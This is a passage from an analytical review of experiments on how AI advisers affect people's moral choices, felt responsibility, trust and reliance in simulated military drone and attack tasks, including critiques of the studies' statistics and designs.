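At the end of each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average rating fell from 84 at Level 0 to 72 at Level 1 and 59 at Level 2 (F(1.61, 45.15) = 15.72, p < 0.001, η² = 0.36). Levels 1 and 2 each differed significantly from Level 0, but not from each other (p = 0.065). Even at Level 2, the average was well above the scale's midpoint of 0.

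Because every cadet answered the same question after each block, some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to feel less responsible with more help. Salatino and colleagues therefore added an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own action, that is harder to adjust deliberately. When people press a key and something happens shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than when a similar movement happens involuntarily. Psychologists call this *intentional binding*, and many use it to measure the sense of agency without asking about it.

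After each decision, the screen went dark for 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and then a tone sounded. The cadets estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers subtracted each estimate from the true average of 500, so a larger result means more binding and supposedly a stronger sense of agency.

The level of assistance had no significant effect on binding (F(1.76, 52.82) = 0.67, p = 0.495), although the researchers had predicted that binding would weaken as assistance increased. They based this prediction partly on an experiment in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), where 13 people supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading to avoid other traffic. At the lowest of four levels, participants chose the new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. The computer took over these steps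 one by one until, at the highest level, participants only watched. After each manoeuvre, they estimated the delay before a message showed whether it had succeeded.

The estimates grew longer with each increase in automation (F(3, 36) = 26.15, p < 0.01), and participants felt less and less that they had caused the manoeuvre. At the highest level there was no button press, so participants judged the delay from a light and a sound, which is a different task. This difference can't fully explain the longer estimates, because they also rose across the three levels where everybody pressed the button.

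The different results may be due to the length of the delays. Berberian and colleagues used delays of 750, 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds, and automation had no significant effect at 750. Two of the cadets' three delays were shorter than 750 milliseconds, and the third was 800. But Berberian and colleagues note that 750 milliseconds is long compared with the delays in earlier binding experiments, so short delays don't generally prevent the effect.

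The difference in what people did seems a better explanation. The aircraft's computer took over parts of the action, whereas the cadets chose, pressed the key and confirmed the choice themselves at every level. Salatino and colleagues similarly suspect that their three conditions were too alike to affect binding. *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* reports a result that fits this explanation. When the experimenters kept the presence of actions and the visual changes the same across conditions, binding no longer differed, even though participants still felt responsible in one condition and not in the other.

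Researchers also dispute whether binding measures agency at all. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) used virtual reality to match what people saw and when, and found as much binding without an intentional action as with one. This suggests that people compress the time between any cause and its effect. *Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) did not replicate this result and found more binding when people acted themselves. While the dispute remains unresolved, the cadets' unchanged binding is weak evidence that their sense of agency stayed the same, and it gives little reason to dismiss their ratings of responsibility.

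Binding did differ between trial types, averaging 119 milliseconds in moral trials, 147 in No Risk trials and 146 in No Enemy trials. The researchers had expected it to be strongest when lives were at stake. They suggest that cadets may have distanced themselves from decisions that could end badly, but they also report a flaw in their program. It used each of the three delays 15 times per block, in random order, without balancing them across trial types. If moral trials happened to get more of the long delays, cadets would have given longer estimates there, and binding would have looked weaker than it was.

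The likely size of this error depends on how the program randomised the delays. If each cadet got a fresh random order, the imbalances would mostly cancel out across the 31 cadets, typically shifting the difference between two trial types by no more than about 9 milliseconds. The observed difference was about 27 milliseconds. If every cadet got the same order, the typical shift would be about 50 milliseconds, enough to explain the whole result. Salatino and colleagues made their data and scripts public, so other researchers could check. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* used a later version of the task and found the opposite pattern, with a stronger implicit sense of agency in moral trials.

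The flaw doesn't affect the comparison between levels of assistance, because every block contained the same number of each delay. It also doesn't affect the ratings of responsibility, which fell at each level while utilitarian choices fell slightly and then rose. The cadets already felt significantly less responsible at Level 1, where the computer recommended nothing and they made the fewest utilitarian choices. A weaker feeling of responsibility therefore doesn't explain why they made more utilitarian choices at Level 2.

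## Later cadet experiments: AI advisers that behave differently, and time pressure

The aid in the original attack task always recommended the option with the lower expected loss, so cadets who obeyed it made the same choices as cadets who used it to catch their own miscalculations. In 2025 the same research group published two more experiments with military participants acting as drone operators. One gave cadets two advisers that behaved differently, and the other gave them less time to decide.

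### An aggressive adviser and a conservative one

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) compared three blocks of the attack task: one without AI support, one with an "Aggressive-AI" and one with a "Conservative-AI". As before, one of the three trial types was morally difficult.

The experiment varied whether the AI adviser was aggressive or conservative, but not its level of autonomy. Both AIs gave input and left the decision to the cadets, who stayed in the loop throughout. The abstract lists choices, felt responsibility and the implicit sense of agency as measures, but not trust. If the two AIs ever gave opposite recommendations in the same situation, at least one of them was wrong by the standard of minimising expected losses, unless the options were tied.

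Advisers that lean in opposite directions can help show why people change their choices. If advice only made cadets better at arithmetic, they would make the same choices with either AI, because the expected losses don't depend on the adviser. If they attack more with the aggressive AI and less with the conservative one, a general improvement in arithmetic can't explain the difference.

But the argument has a gap, because advice can also affect *which* calculations people check. Someone who is about to hold fire has a reason to recheck her calculations when the adviser recommends attacking, but not when it agrees with her. An aggressive adviser would then lead cadets to correct mistaken decisions to hold fire but not mistaken decisions to attack, and a conservative adviser would have the opposite effect. Attack rates would shift toward the adviser's recommendations even if nobody deferred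 to it.

Suppose there are 100 moral trials, and attacking has the lower expected loss in half of them. Without advice, a cadet makes the utilitarian choice in 84, roughly the estimated share at the lowest level of assistance in the original experiment, and her 16 mistakes are split evenly between attacking and holding fire. To keep the example simple, let one adviser always recommend attacking and the other always recommend holding fire:

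| Adviser | How the cadet uses the advice | Attacks | Utilitarian choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | 84 |
| Always recommends attacking | Rechecks whenever they disagree, and corrects every mistake she finds | 58 | 92 |
| Always recommends attacking | Gives in to 8 of the 50 disagreements at random | 58 | 79 |
| Always recommends holding fire | Rechecks whenever they disagree, and corrects every mistake she finds | 42 | 92 |
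| Always recommends holding fire | Gives in to 8 of the 50 disagreements at random | 42 | 79 |

The attack rates are the same whether a cadet rechecks or gives in to the adviser, but rechecking raises the number of utilitarian choices and giving in lowers it. The most informative trials are therefore those where the adviser recommends the option with more expected deaths. If cadets choose that option more often than they do without advice, the adviser has made their choices less utilitarian.

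Rechecking can only remove mistakes, so it can't open a gap between the two attack rates larger than the share of mistakes people make without advice, which is 16 percentage points in this example. With a gap of 30 points, at least some cadets must have deferred to the adviser, adopted its priorities or changed their choices for some other reason unrelated to arithmetic.

### What the adviser experiment found

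Salatino and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the system's input influenced cadets' decisions in the morally difficult situations. This is evidence that the advisers affected choices, but by itself it doesn't establish that choices followed the adviser in both directions. Attack rates that rose with the aggressive AI and fell with the conservative one would fit the conclusion, but it would fit just as well if cadets heeded only the conservative AI or became more cautious with either.

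Advice might shift cadets' choices in only one direction. In a doctoral dissertation using nine sacrificial dilemmas, Wolff found that advice to respect a moral rule reliably increased choices that respected it, while utilitarian advice had little effect. The stakes may matter too. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found strong evidence of aversion to algorithmic advice in military decisions, especially when collateral damage was high. If cadets react the same way, they might discount an aggressive adviser's advice in the trials where following it would kill the most people.

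Some people may also ignore military decision aids altogether. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre had participants make moral decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. They concluded that people who work with an AI-based support system may not always believe its data, contrary to what most researchers in the area assume.

The abstract mentions an influence only in morally difficult trials, but it is hard to establish that the influence was confined to them, because easy trials like those in the original task leave little room for one. Only bad advice could reveal an effect in easy trials, such as a recommendation to hold fire when an attack would endanger nobody. If cadets rejected such advice in easy trials and accepted equally bad advice in hard ones, the most likely reason would be that they were surer of themselves in the easy trials, so the difference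 would not show that moral questions make people especially suggestible. Uncertainty also made people follow the AI more in the image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, which involved no moral question.

Cadets who saw both advisers may have reacted to the contrast between them. After working with an AI that favours attacking, a cadet may notice that the next one is more cautious, and either conclude that neither is neutral or guess what the experiment is about. The order of the advisers could then matter, as it could in *Robots in the moral loop*, where participants received opposing advice in sequence.

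### Less responsibility with either adviser

Cadets felt less responsible for their decisions with either AI than without one. The group had earlier theorized that people who feel less responsible attack more readily. If that were the main way an AI affects choices, both AIs should have increased attacks. If the conservative AI instead reduced attacks while also reducing felt responsibility, something other than responsibility determined the direction of the change, and the obvious candidate is the content of the advice.

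The stronger implicit sense of agency in moral trials does not conflict with the lower ratings of responsibility, because the first result compares difficult with easy trials and the second compares blocks with and without an AI. Neither result compares AIs that behave differently, so neither is good evidence for the abstract's broader conclusion that AI *behaviour* alters the sense of agency. If responsibility falls with both an aggressive and a conservative adviser, the cause may be the presence of an adviser rather than its behaviour.

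A cadet may also hand over some responsibility because she thinks the adviser has already dealt with the moral question. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee an AI, participants seem to have treated the AI as a moral agent. The paper raises the concern that overseers might falsely assume an AI's recommendations take moral considerations into account. A cadet who assumed this could follow an aggressive adviser because she thought it had weighed the harm to bystanders, or a conservative one because she thought it had weighed the risk of leaving an enemy alive. Researchers could check for this assumption simply by asking cadets what they thought each AI was trying to achieve.

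### Fifteen seconds or four

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), the same four researchers tested whether people rely more on an AI when they have to hurry. The participants were 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, nine of them women, with an average age of 26.

The scenarios were more varied than in the original task. An attack could harm civilians or infrastructure as well as allies, and holding fire could also have bad consequences, such as allied losses. "Moral" trials combined a military advantage with a high potential for harm. "Attack" trials had enemies and no risk to civilians or infrastructure, and "No-Attack" trials had either no enemies or a risk that exceeded the military benefit.

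Participants completed four blocks, one for each combination of AI support (with or without) and time limit (15 or 4 seconds). Each block had 15 trials of each type, so each person made 180 decisions. The AI gave its recommendation after participants reviewed the scenario and before they made their final decision. They then saw an image of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

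The AI was either absent or giving advice, so the experiment did not compare aids at different levels of autonomy. It also did not measure trust. The paper doesn't describe the rule behind the AI's recommendations or report whether any were wrong. Participants could not reliably judge a recommendation by its outcome, because either choice could turn out well or badly, and sound advice that led to a bad result could look like a mistake.

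The paper reports only one effect on attacks, that of trial type (F(1.02, 27.68) = 225.65, p < 0.001, η² = 0.89). Participants attacked in 95.8% of Attack trials, 60.3% of Moral trials and 1.8% of No-Attack trials. Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower rate in Moral trials as a sign of more careful decisions, but people would also attack less often if attacking were the worse option in some of those trials. The result confirms that participants distinguished between the types of trial, but it provides little evidence about the AI.

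Responsibility is where the AI and the time limit made a difference:

| Average responsibility rating, from −100 to 100 | | |
|---|---|---|
| AI support | Without AI: 75.2 | With AI: 69.1 |
| Time limit, all trials | 15 seconds: 73.3 | 4 seconds: 70.8 |
| Time limit, Moral trials only | 15 seconds: 73.8 | 4 seconds: 70.3 |

The AI (F(1, 33) = 11.03, p = 0.002, η² = 0.25) and the time limit (F(1, 33) = 7.24, p = 0.01, η² = 0.18) both had significant effects. The effect of the time limit depended on the type of trial (p = 0.02). Under time pressure, ratings fell by 3.5 points in Moral trials, which implies an average fall of about 1.9 points in the other two types.

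These changes are small on a 200-point scale. In the original task, ratings fell by 25 points between the lowest and the highest level of assistance. Ratings may have changed more there because cadets gave a single rating after each block, when they could easily look back on how much help they had received. Here they rated every decision separately, just after seeing its outcome, and the outcome may have influenced the rating more than the AI did.

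### Did time pressure raise reliance?

Salatino and colleagues predicted that time pressure would make participants rely more on the AI's advice. They interpret the lower responsibility ratings at 4 seconds as support for the hypothesis that time pressure increases mental load and may lead to over-reliance.

The ratings don't support this interpretation. The effect of the time limit is averaged over blocks with and without the AI, and participants couldn't over-rely on the AI in blocks where they didn't have it. If over-reliance were the cause, the time limit should have reduced feelings of responsibility mainly in the blocks with the AI, but the paper reports no such interaction. A simpler explanation is that people feel less responsible for any decision they are forced to rush.

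The paper doesn't report how often participants agreed with the AI, how often its advice changed their minds, how quickly they responded, or any measure of accuracy beyond the attack rates. The experiment therefore can't show whether time pressure made participants rely more on the AI or only made them faster and less accurate.

Separating these possibilities requires testing people both with wrong advice and without advice at each time limit. Suppose people working alone choose wrongly in 10% of trials with 15 seconds and 28% with 4 seconds, and wrong advice raises these rates to 25% and 40%. People agree with the wrong advice much more often when they have less time. But at both time limits, the advice turns one in six of the choices that would otherwise have been right into wrong ones (15 out of 90 and 12 out of 72). In this example, time pressure makes people less accurate without making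 them rely more on the AI.

Higher reliance under time pressure would not necessarily be over-reliance either. If the aid in this example is right 85% of the time and people can't tell when it is wrong, they should keep their own answer when they have 15 seconds and defer to the aid when they have only 4.

Two earlier experiments that Salatino and colleagues describe come closer to measuring reliance. Rieger and Manzey had people screen luggage with either 9 or 4.5 seconds for each X-ray image. Time pressure affected performance with or without an aid, which suggests that at least part of the harm was a general loss of accuracy. People with an aid agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds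 than with 25. This is decent evidence that hurried people let more bad advice through, though they may have run out of time to check the advice rather than given it more weight.

Missed deadlines are a further problem for the cadet experiment. If a participant didn't decide in time, the program moved on to the next trial. Moral decisions took 4.6 seconds on average in the original task, which used different displays, so the 4-second limit might have cut off many decisions in this one. The paper doesn't report how many trials ended this way or how the analysis treated them. If the analysis left them out, the remaining decisions under the 4-second limit would come disproportionately from easy scenarios and quick participants, which could hide an effect of time pressure.

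The degrees of freedom also imply that the analysis of attacks included about 28 of the 36 participants, compared with 34 in the analysis of responsibility. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the missing participants often ran out of time, the analysis excluded those whom the time limit affected most.

The experiment would have been much more informative if the researchers had recorded each participant's provisional choice before the AI gave its advice, then calculated a switch rate. This would have been a small change to the procedure, because participants already reviewed each scenario at that stage. Fitting both choices into 4 seconds would be difficult, but separate time limits for each would solve the problem.

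### The group's publications in 2026

Salatino's publication list at the Royal Military Academy includes no new experiment with the attack task in 2026, but the list is incomplete. It omits the journal version of the original study, published in *Acta Psychologica* in 2025. It also shows that Salatino and Lo Bue are members of a project on autonomous systems for military operations that runs until August 2027.

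The group's only related publication from 2026 on that list, the editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026), introduces four studies by other researchers. In one, Petersen and Almor described harm caused by an artificial system, presenting the system either as an agent ("Dr. AI advised") or as a tool that somebody used to give advice. The wording significantly changed how people assigned responsibility, particularly people with little experience of such systems. Cadets might therefore rate responsibility differently if the instructions presented the same recommendation as the output of a calculation rather than the advice of an AI.

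## Adviser or decider: drone missions with human and AI experts

The computer in the cadet experiments could recommend an attack but not launch one. Tolmeijer and colleagues designed drone missions in which an expert advised some participants and made each decision for others, who could veto it. Every participant worked with a human expert in one mission and an AI in another.

The experiment varied autonomy and measured people's trust, sense of responsibility and, more crudely, reliance. It also recorded whose lives they chose to risk, but the paper doesn't report how often they chose the option with the fewest expected deaths. None of the earlier drone or cadet experiments came as close to studying autonomy, trust, reliance and moral choice together.

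### Gas masks and a falling drone

The researchers recruited 428 members of the public online, with an average age of 26. A mentor called Captain Smith trained them as drone operators in a simulation built with professional game designers. They then flew two missions of four decisions each, one with the human expert and one with the AI expert, in random order. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to experts who either advised or decided, and to a goal of either saving lives or limiting deaths.

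Participants trying to save lives chose where to deliver gas masks, and those trying to limit deaths chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone on its way to a full football stadium. A map showed the three possible places, the number of people at each, the probability that they would be saved or killed, and the expert's choice. Participants had 30 seconds for each decision.

The researchers selected the four scenarios that had divided people most in a pretest of a larger set. This was sensible because advice can change more decisions when people disagree.

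Both the AI and the human expert were fictitious. In *The Right Thing To Do?*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, Tolmeijer (2022) calls the AI a "Wizard of Oz" application, meaning that the researchers simulated it instead of building it.

Both experts used two rules. In two of the four decisions they maximised the probability of a good outcome, and in the other two they maximised expected utility, which is the probability multiplied by the number of people. Here is how the rules apply to the example with 34, 87 and 92 people:

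| Option | Expected number of people | When saving lives | When limiting deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% chance for 34 people | 0.83 × 34 = 28.2 | Most likely to succeed | Fewest expected deaths |
| 51% chance for 87 people | 0.51 × 87 = 44.4 | Most expected lives saved | Best by neither rule |
| 48% chance for 92 people | 0.48 × 92 = 44.2 | Best by neither rule | Least likely to kill |

(The paper spells out the probability rule only for saving lives. When limiting deaths, it presumably favours the place where the crash is least likely to kill people.)

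The two rules lead to different choices in both kinds of mission. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that the experts never gave "bad" advice, meaning advice with a clearly low probability of success or a clearly low utility. But in the gas-mask example, following the probability rule lowers the expected number of lives saved from 44 to 28, and in the stadium example it adds 16 expected deaths. If the other problems were similar, half of the advice was clearly wrong by utilitarian calculation.

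That would let the experiment separate following an expert from choosing the utilitarian option. If people accepted the two kinds of advice equally often, the expert's opinion would seem to matter more to them than the expected number of deaths. If they accepted utility advice much more often, they were probably doing some of the arithmetic themselves. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not report reliance separately for the two kinds of advice, but they suggest that future work examine whether people's own moral preferences affected which advice they followed. The cleaned data are public, so other researchers could do both analyses.

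### Agreeing with the expert about half the time

The paper counts participants as relying on the expert if their final choice matched the expert's. Participants saw the expert's choice before making their own, so this is an agreement rate. The paper's word for rejecting the expert's option is "switching", the reverse of the switch rate in studies where people switch *to* the advice. These are the percentages who rejected each expert's option:

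| Decision | Rejected the human expert | Rejected the AI | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 52% | 0.558 |
| Second | 49% | 55% | 0.454 |
| Third | 46% | 39% | 0.002 |
| Fourth | 43% | 38% | < 0.001 |
| Average | 47% | 46% | |

(The results section calls these four "missions", but they are evidently the four decisions within each mission.)

Over all four decisions, people accepted the AI's option 54% of the time and the human expert's 53% of the time. The abstract states that people accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. That is true of the last two decisions, but in the first two, people accepted the human's slightly more often.

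People who ignored the experts could have produced almost the same average. If the two rules recommend different options in every problem, a participant who always picks the option with the best expected number will agree with the expert in two of the four decisions, the ones where the expert uses the same rule. Someone who always picks the best probability will also agree half the time. A participant who chose among the three options at random would agree less often, about a third of the time.

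An average of 53% or 54% is therefore very weak evidence that anyone relied on either expert. Agreement with the AI rose from 48% in the first decision to 62% in the fourth, whereas a person who sticks to one rule should agree about half the time throughout. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people relied on the experts more once they had seen no serious mistakes. But they randomised the order of the two kinds of advice and don't say whether they also randomised the order of the scenarios, so the later scenarios may have been ones where more people already liked the expert's option.

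The reported significance tests don't fit the percentages either. The paper used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who accepted only the human's option with the number who accepted only the AI's. In the second decision, the rejection rates for the two experts differ by six percentage points, or about 26 people out of 428. With a gap of that size, the p-value would be largest if nearly everyone had accepted one expert's option and rejected the other's. Even then it would be at most about 0.3, but the paper reports 0.454.

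In the fourth decision, a gap of only five points has a p-value below 0.001. That is possible only if all but about 50 people either accepted both experts or rejected both. If people's decisions about the two experts were unrelated, the p-value would be about 0.15.

The paper also reports that reliance on the AI rose significantly between the third and fourth decisions (p < 0.001), but the rejection rate fell only from 39% to 38%, which is too small a change to be that significant in this sample. The result may refer to the much larger drop between the second and third decisions. Until someone reanalyses the data, the claim that people came to rely more on the AI than on the human is shaky.

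### A change in autonomy that changed little for the participant

Whether the expert advised or decided had no significant effect on trust in the AI (F(1, 461) = 2.2, p = 0.136, η² = 0.005) or in the human expert (F(1, 461) = 0.3, p = 0.533, η² < 0.001).

The 461 degrees of freedom do not match a sample of 428. The analysis compared eight groups, formed by two levels of autonomy, two kinds of mission and two orders of experts. With all interactions included, 461 degrees of freedom would require 469 people. The comparison of how responsible people felt with each expert has 936 degrees of freedom, which also implies 469 people.

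The likely explanation is that these analyses included 41 of the 47 people the paper reports excluding for missing a deadline. This probably does little harm to the results on trust, since people who ran out of time on one decision can still say how much they trusted the expert.

The F value and the spread of the ratings imply that average trust in the AI differed by about 0.15 points on a 0-to-7 scale between the two levels of autonomy, but the paper doesn't report which level had the higher ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 points in one direction to 0.35 in the other, which is good evidence that this particular change in autonomy didn't have a large effect on overall trust.

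The study is weaker evidence about moral trust, where handing the decision to a machine might matter most. The paper reports no significant effect of the level of autonomy on moral trust but gives no figures. Ratings of the AI's moral qualities varied so widely that a true difference of 0.4 points would have had only a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance.

A logistic regression of reliance gave a coefficient of 0.369 for autonomy (p = 0.068), which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.45 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 2.15). The paper doesn't specify how the outcome or the two groups were coded, so it is unclear whether reliance was higher on experts who decided or on those who advised. A positive coefficient indicates more reliance in the group coded as 1 if an outcome of 1 meant accepting the expert's option, but less if it meant rejecting it.

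If one group accepted 54% of the expert's options, an odds ratio of 1.45 means that the other accepted about 63%, with a confidence interval from 53% to 72%. The effect was not significant, but the data are consistent with anything from practically no difference to one of 18 percentage points, which would matter a great deal in a real rescue service.

The regression also seems to have used little of the available data. Its standard error of 0.202 is about what one yes-or-no outcome per participant would give. Each participant made eight decisions, and if these were independent, using them all would have reduced the standard error to about 0.07. Decisions by the same person are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller, but the analysis would probably still have been much more sensitive. The paper doesn't explain how eight decisions became one outcome.

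Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that the level of autonomy may matter less than people think, as long as a human is ultimately responsible. Their description of the design gives a simpler explanation, which is that the two groups differed mainly in whether the simulation described the expert's preselected option as advice or as a decision. In both groups, that option was the default, and participants who disagreed had to choose another. So even the "adviser's" option took effect if participants did nothing, which is normally a feature of systems that decide. The instructions also told everyone that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

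Confusion probably doesn't explain the null result, because the researchers excluded 141 people who failed a question about the interface, such as how to veto a decision. But people who understood the interface would also have understood that they had much the same control in either group.

How the study handled missed deadlines may have further narrowed the difference between an expert that advises and one that decides. If an expert decides unless somebody objects, its decision should stand when the 30 seconds run out. The paper instead describes decisions as missing data when people ran out of time. Excluding these people removes the cases in which being able to veto a decision differs most from receiving advice.

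Tolmeijer and colleagues acknowledge that the change was subtle and expect a larger one, such as removing the human altogether, to have a greater effect. The drone-labelling experiment by Rebensky and colleagues changed how much work participants had to do as well as the wording, and also found no significant effect on trust. Given both results, trust is unlikely to change much merely because an aid moves a step or two up the scale, but neither study shows what happens when people lose control over the outcome.

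### A more capable AI and a more moral human

The difference between the human and the AI affected people's ratings much more than the difference between advising and deciding:

| Average rating | Human expert | AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust, 0 to 7 | 5.15 | 5.66 | 0.52 |
| Moral trust, 0 to 7 | 5.00 | 4.46 | 0.30 |
| Overall trust, 0 to 7 | 5.11 | 5.36 | 0.24 |
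| Moral responsibility, 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 2.64 | 1.0 |

All four differences are significant (p < 0.001). The two experts gave advice of the same quality, so the differences in trust must come mostly from what people already believed about humans and machines. People can reasonably expect an AI to be better at multiplying probabilities by numbers of people, and four decisions with each expert gave participants little reason to change their minds.

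People rated both experts' trustworthiness at the same time, after the missions. This makes the experts easy to compare, but it may also have exaggerated the gap between their scores, because someone who sees "human" and "AI" side by side next to the word "sincere" may feel that the two should get different scores.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) reports a vignette experiment that avoids this problem and also found a gap in moral trust. It used the same 16-item questionnaire, with four items each on whether an adviser is ethical, sincere, reliable and capable. Each participant read about only one adviser, either a human or a robot, who told a repairman whether to divert a runaway mine train so that it would kill one miner instead of four. The human received more moral trust than the robot (4.55 against 3.66).

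The AI had an advantage in capacity trust, but Starr and colleagues found no overall difference between human and robot. The robot scored higher when it recommended diverting the train (5.15 against 4.66) and lower when it recommended doing nothing (3.86 against 4.19), although the evidence for the second difference was inconclusive. So people's trust in a machine's competence can depend on whether they like its moral advice. This is another reason to wish Tolmeijer and colleagues had separated the decisions in which the experts used different rules.

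The "Does Not Fit" option creates a further problem for the moral-trust score in the drone missions. On average, about 121 people ticked it for each moral item when rating the AI, and about 45 did when rating the human. Participants most often rejected words such as "sincere" and "has integrity". For capacity items, the pattern was reversed, with an average of about 11 people ticking it for the AI and 21 for the human.

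A person who ticked "Does Not Fit" for all eight moral items would have no moral-trust score, yet the degrees of freedom imply that the comparison included all 428 people. Perhaps everyone rated at least one item, or the researchers assigned a number such as zero to people without a score. The second possibility would help explain why the AI's moral-trust scores varied almost twice as much as the human's (standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.17).

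If 15% of participants had received a zero for this reason, for example, the other 85% would have given the AI an average of 5.25 (4.46 ÷ 0.85), which is higher than the human's 5.00. This would suggest that some people consider moral trust in an AI meaningless, while the rest morally trust an AI about as much as they trust a human.

The vignette experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Starr and colleagues removed participants who rejected the idea of blaming a robot (39% of those assigned to read about one), and the remaining participants still trusted the robot less on moral grounds. The gap is therefore probably real, but the figures of 4.46 and 5.00 may not reflect its size accurately.

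Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that trust in the AI's capabilities outweighed the lack of moral trust when people decided whether to rely on it. The averages are compatible with this, but the paper reports no analysis of whether people who trusted an expert more also followed it more often. People agreed with the two experts at almost equal rates, so it is just as possible that neither kind of trust had much influence on their decisions.

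### Responsibility for the AI, its programmer and its seller

After each mission, participants rated how far they held themselves and others "morally responsible for the collateral damage", from 1 to 7. They rated the human expert at 4.39, the AI at 2.64, the AI's programmer at 3.69 and its seller at 3.81. The ratings for the programmer and seller did not differ significantly. Participants felt equally responsible whether they worked with the human or the AI (p = 0.940).

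Tolmeijer and colleagues describe this as a shift of responsibility from the AI to the people who made and sold it. The ratings don't quite establish a shift, because participants rated the programmer and seller only after the AI mission. They didn't rate the human expert's instructor or commanding officer, who might have scored just as high. The ratings also didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant could hold the programmer responsible without holding anyone else less responsible.

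Autonomy had no significant effect on how responsible participants felt, or on how responsible they considered either expert. The cadets, by contrast, felt less responsible as the computer gave them more assistance. The difference may arise because participants were told that they were ultimately responsible, and someone who has just been told this is likely to repeat it when asked.

The one exception was the programmer, whose responsibility rating was reported as significantly higher when the AI decided than when it advised (p = 0.016), although the averages were 3.70 and 3.69. A difference of 0.01 can't be significant by itself with ratings that vary this much. The effect of autonomy on this rating also depended on the kind of mission and the order of the experts, so the result may describe only part of the sample. The researchers tested six responsibility ratings for an effect of autonomy.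 If autonomy affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p below 0.05 would still be about one in four.

A later experiment removed more of people's control and did find an effect. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies and had seven seconds to choose among six actions. An AI left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for others. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

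People who could choose only one action felt less responsible than those who could choose among two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly. This fits the null result in the drone missions, where participants had all three options both when the expert advised and when the expert decided. On this evidence, people feel less responsible when they have no real alternative, but modestly reducing their options makes little difference. Participants in that study held the AI and its developer about equally responsible.

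Results also differ on whether people hold an AI less responsible than a human for the same decision. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people in each. One covered human and AI advisers, and the other covered human and AI decision-makers. Participants judged eight kinds of responsibility, including blame, a duty to compensate victims and the task of protecting defendants' rights.

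People considered the AI and the human similarly blameworthy and similarly responsible for causing the outcome. But they gave humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties, such as the authority to prevent further offences or an obligation to protect a defendant's rights.

The question about collateral damage in the drone missions concerns something that has already happened, so Lima and colleagues' results would suggest similar ratings for the human and the AI, but the ratings differed by a full standard deviation. The wording may explain this, since people may be willing to blame a machine but hesitate to call it "morally responsible". Another possible reason is that participants could also assign responsibility to a programmer and a seller, which may have made them more comfortable giving the AI a low rating. A study that asked several questions about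 responsibility after the same drone mission could distinguish these explanations.

### Advice that was never obviously bad

Tolmeijer and colleagues kept the quality of advice constant so that differences between the experts would reflect people's general impressions rather than the experts' performance. This makes the comparison between the human and the AI fairer, but it prevents the experiment from testing calibration.

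Such a test requires reliability to vary. Researchers could make one expert right 95% of the time and another 60%, and see whether people trust the first more. They could also make one expert fail on a recognisable kind of problem, and see whether people overrule it there. The record from the drone missions would have been the same whether an operator accepted everything without reading it or checked every figure and found the advice acceptable.

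The two rules don't solve this problem. Participants didn't know which goal the expert was meant to pursue, so it is hard to call an expert reliable or unreliable when it maximises expected utility in one decision and probability in the next. If participants had known that the goal was to minimise expected deaths, they could have recognised the probability-based advice as wrong.

In an earlier experiment in Tolmeijer's dissertation that did vary an AI's accuracy, mistakes reduced both trust and reliance, especially when they came during a person's first interaction with the system. Other research cited in the drone paper found that people lose trust faster in an AI than in a human expert after seeing a mistake. Participants' higher capacity trust in the AI may therefore depend on their never having seen it fail. One obviously bad recommendation early in the mission might have led them to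 put more capacity trust in the human expert.

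## Random advice on whether to fire

The experts in the drone missions never gave obviously bad advice, so those missions couldn't show how people respond to an aid that deserves no trust. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two preregistered experiments. Participants classified a target as enemy or civilian, then heard an artificial agent agree or disagree at random. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

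Participants committed to an answer before receiving the agent's advice, so the experiments measured reliance directly, by how often they switched. The experiments also measured how intelligent people thought the agent was, which is close to capacity trust. Every agent only advised, so autonomy did not vary. The rules fixed the right answer (kill enemies, spare civilians), so a wrong shot reflects a mistaken identification, not a moral view.

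### A memory test with a missile at the end

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100, heard the robot's opinion, then answered and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, they chose to fire or withdraw, and were not told whether they had been right.

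The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe policy.

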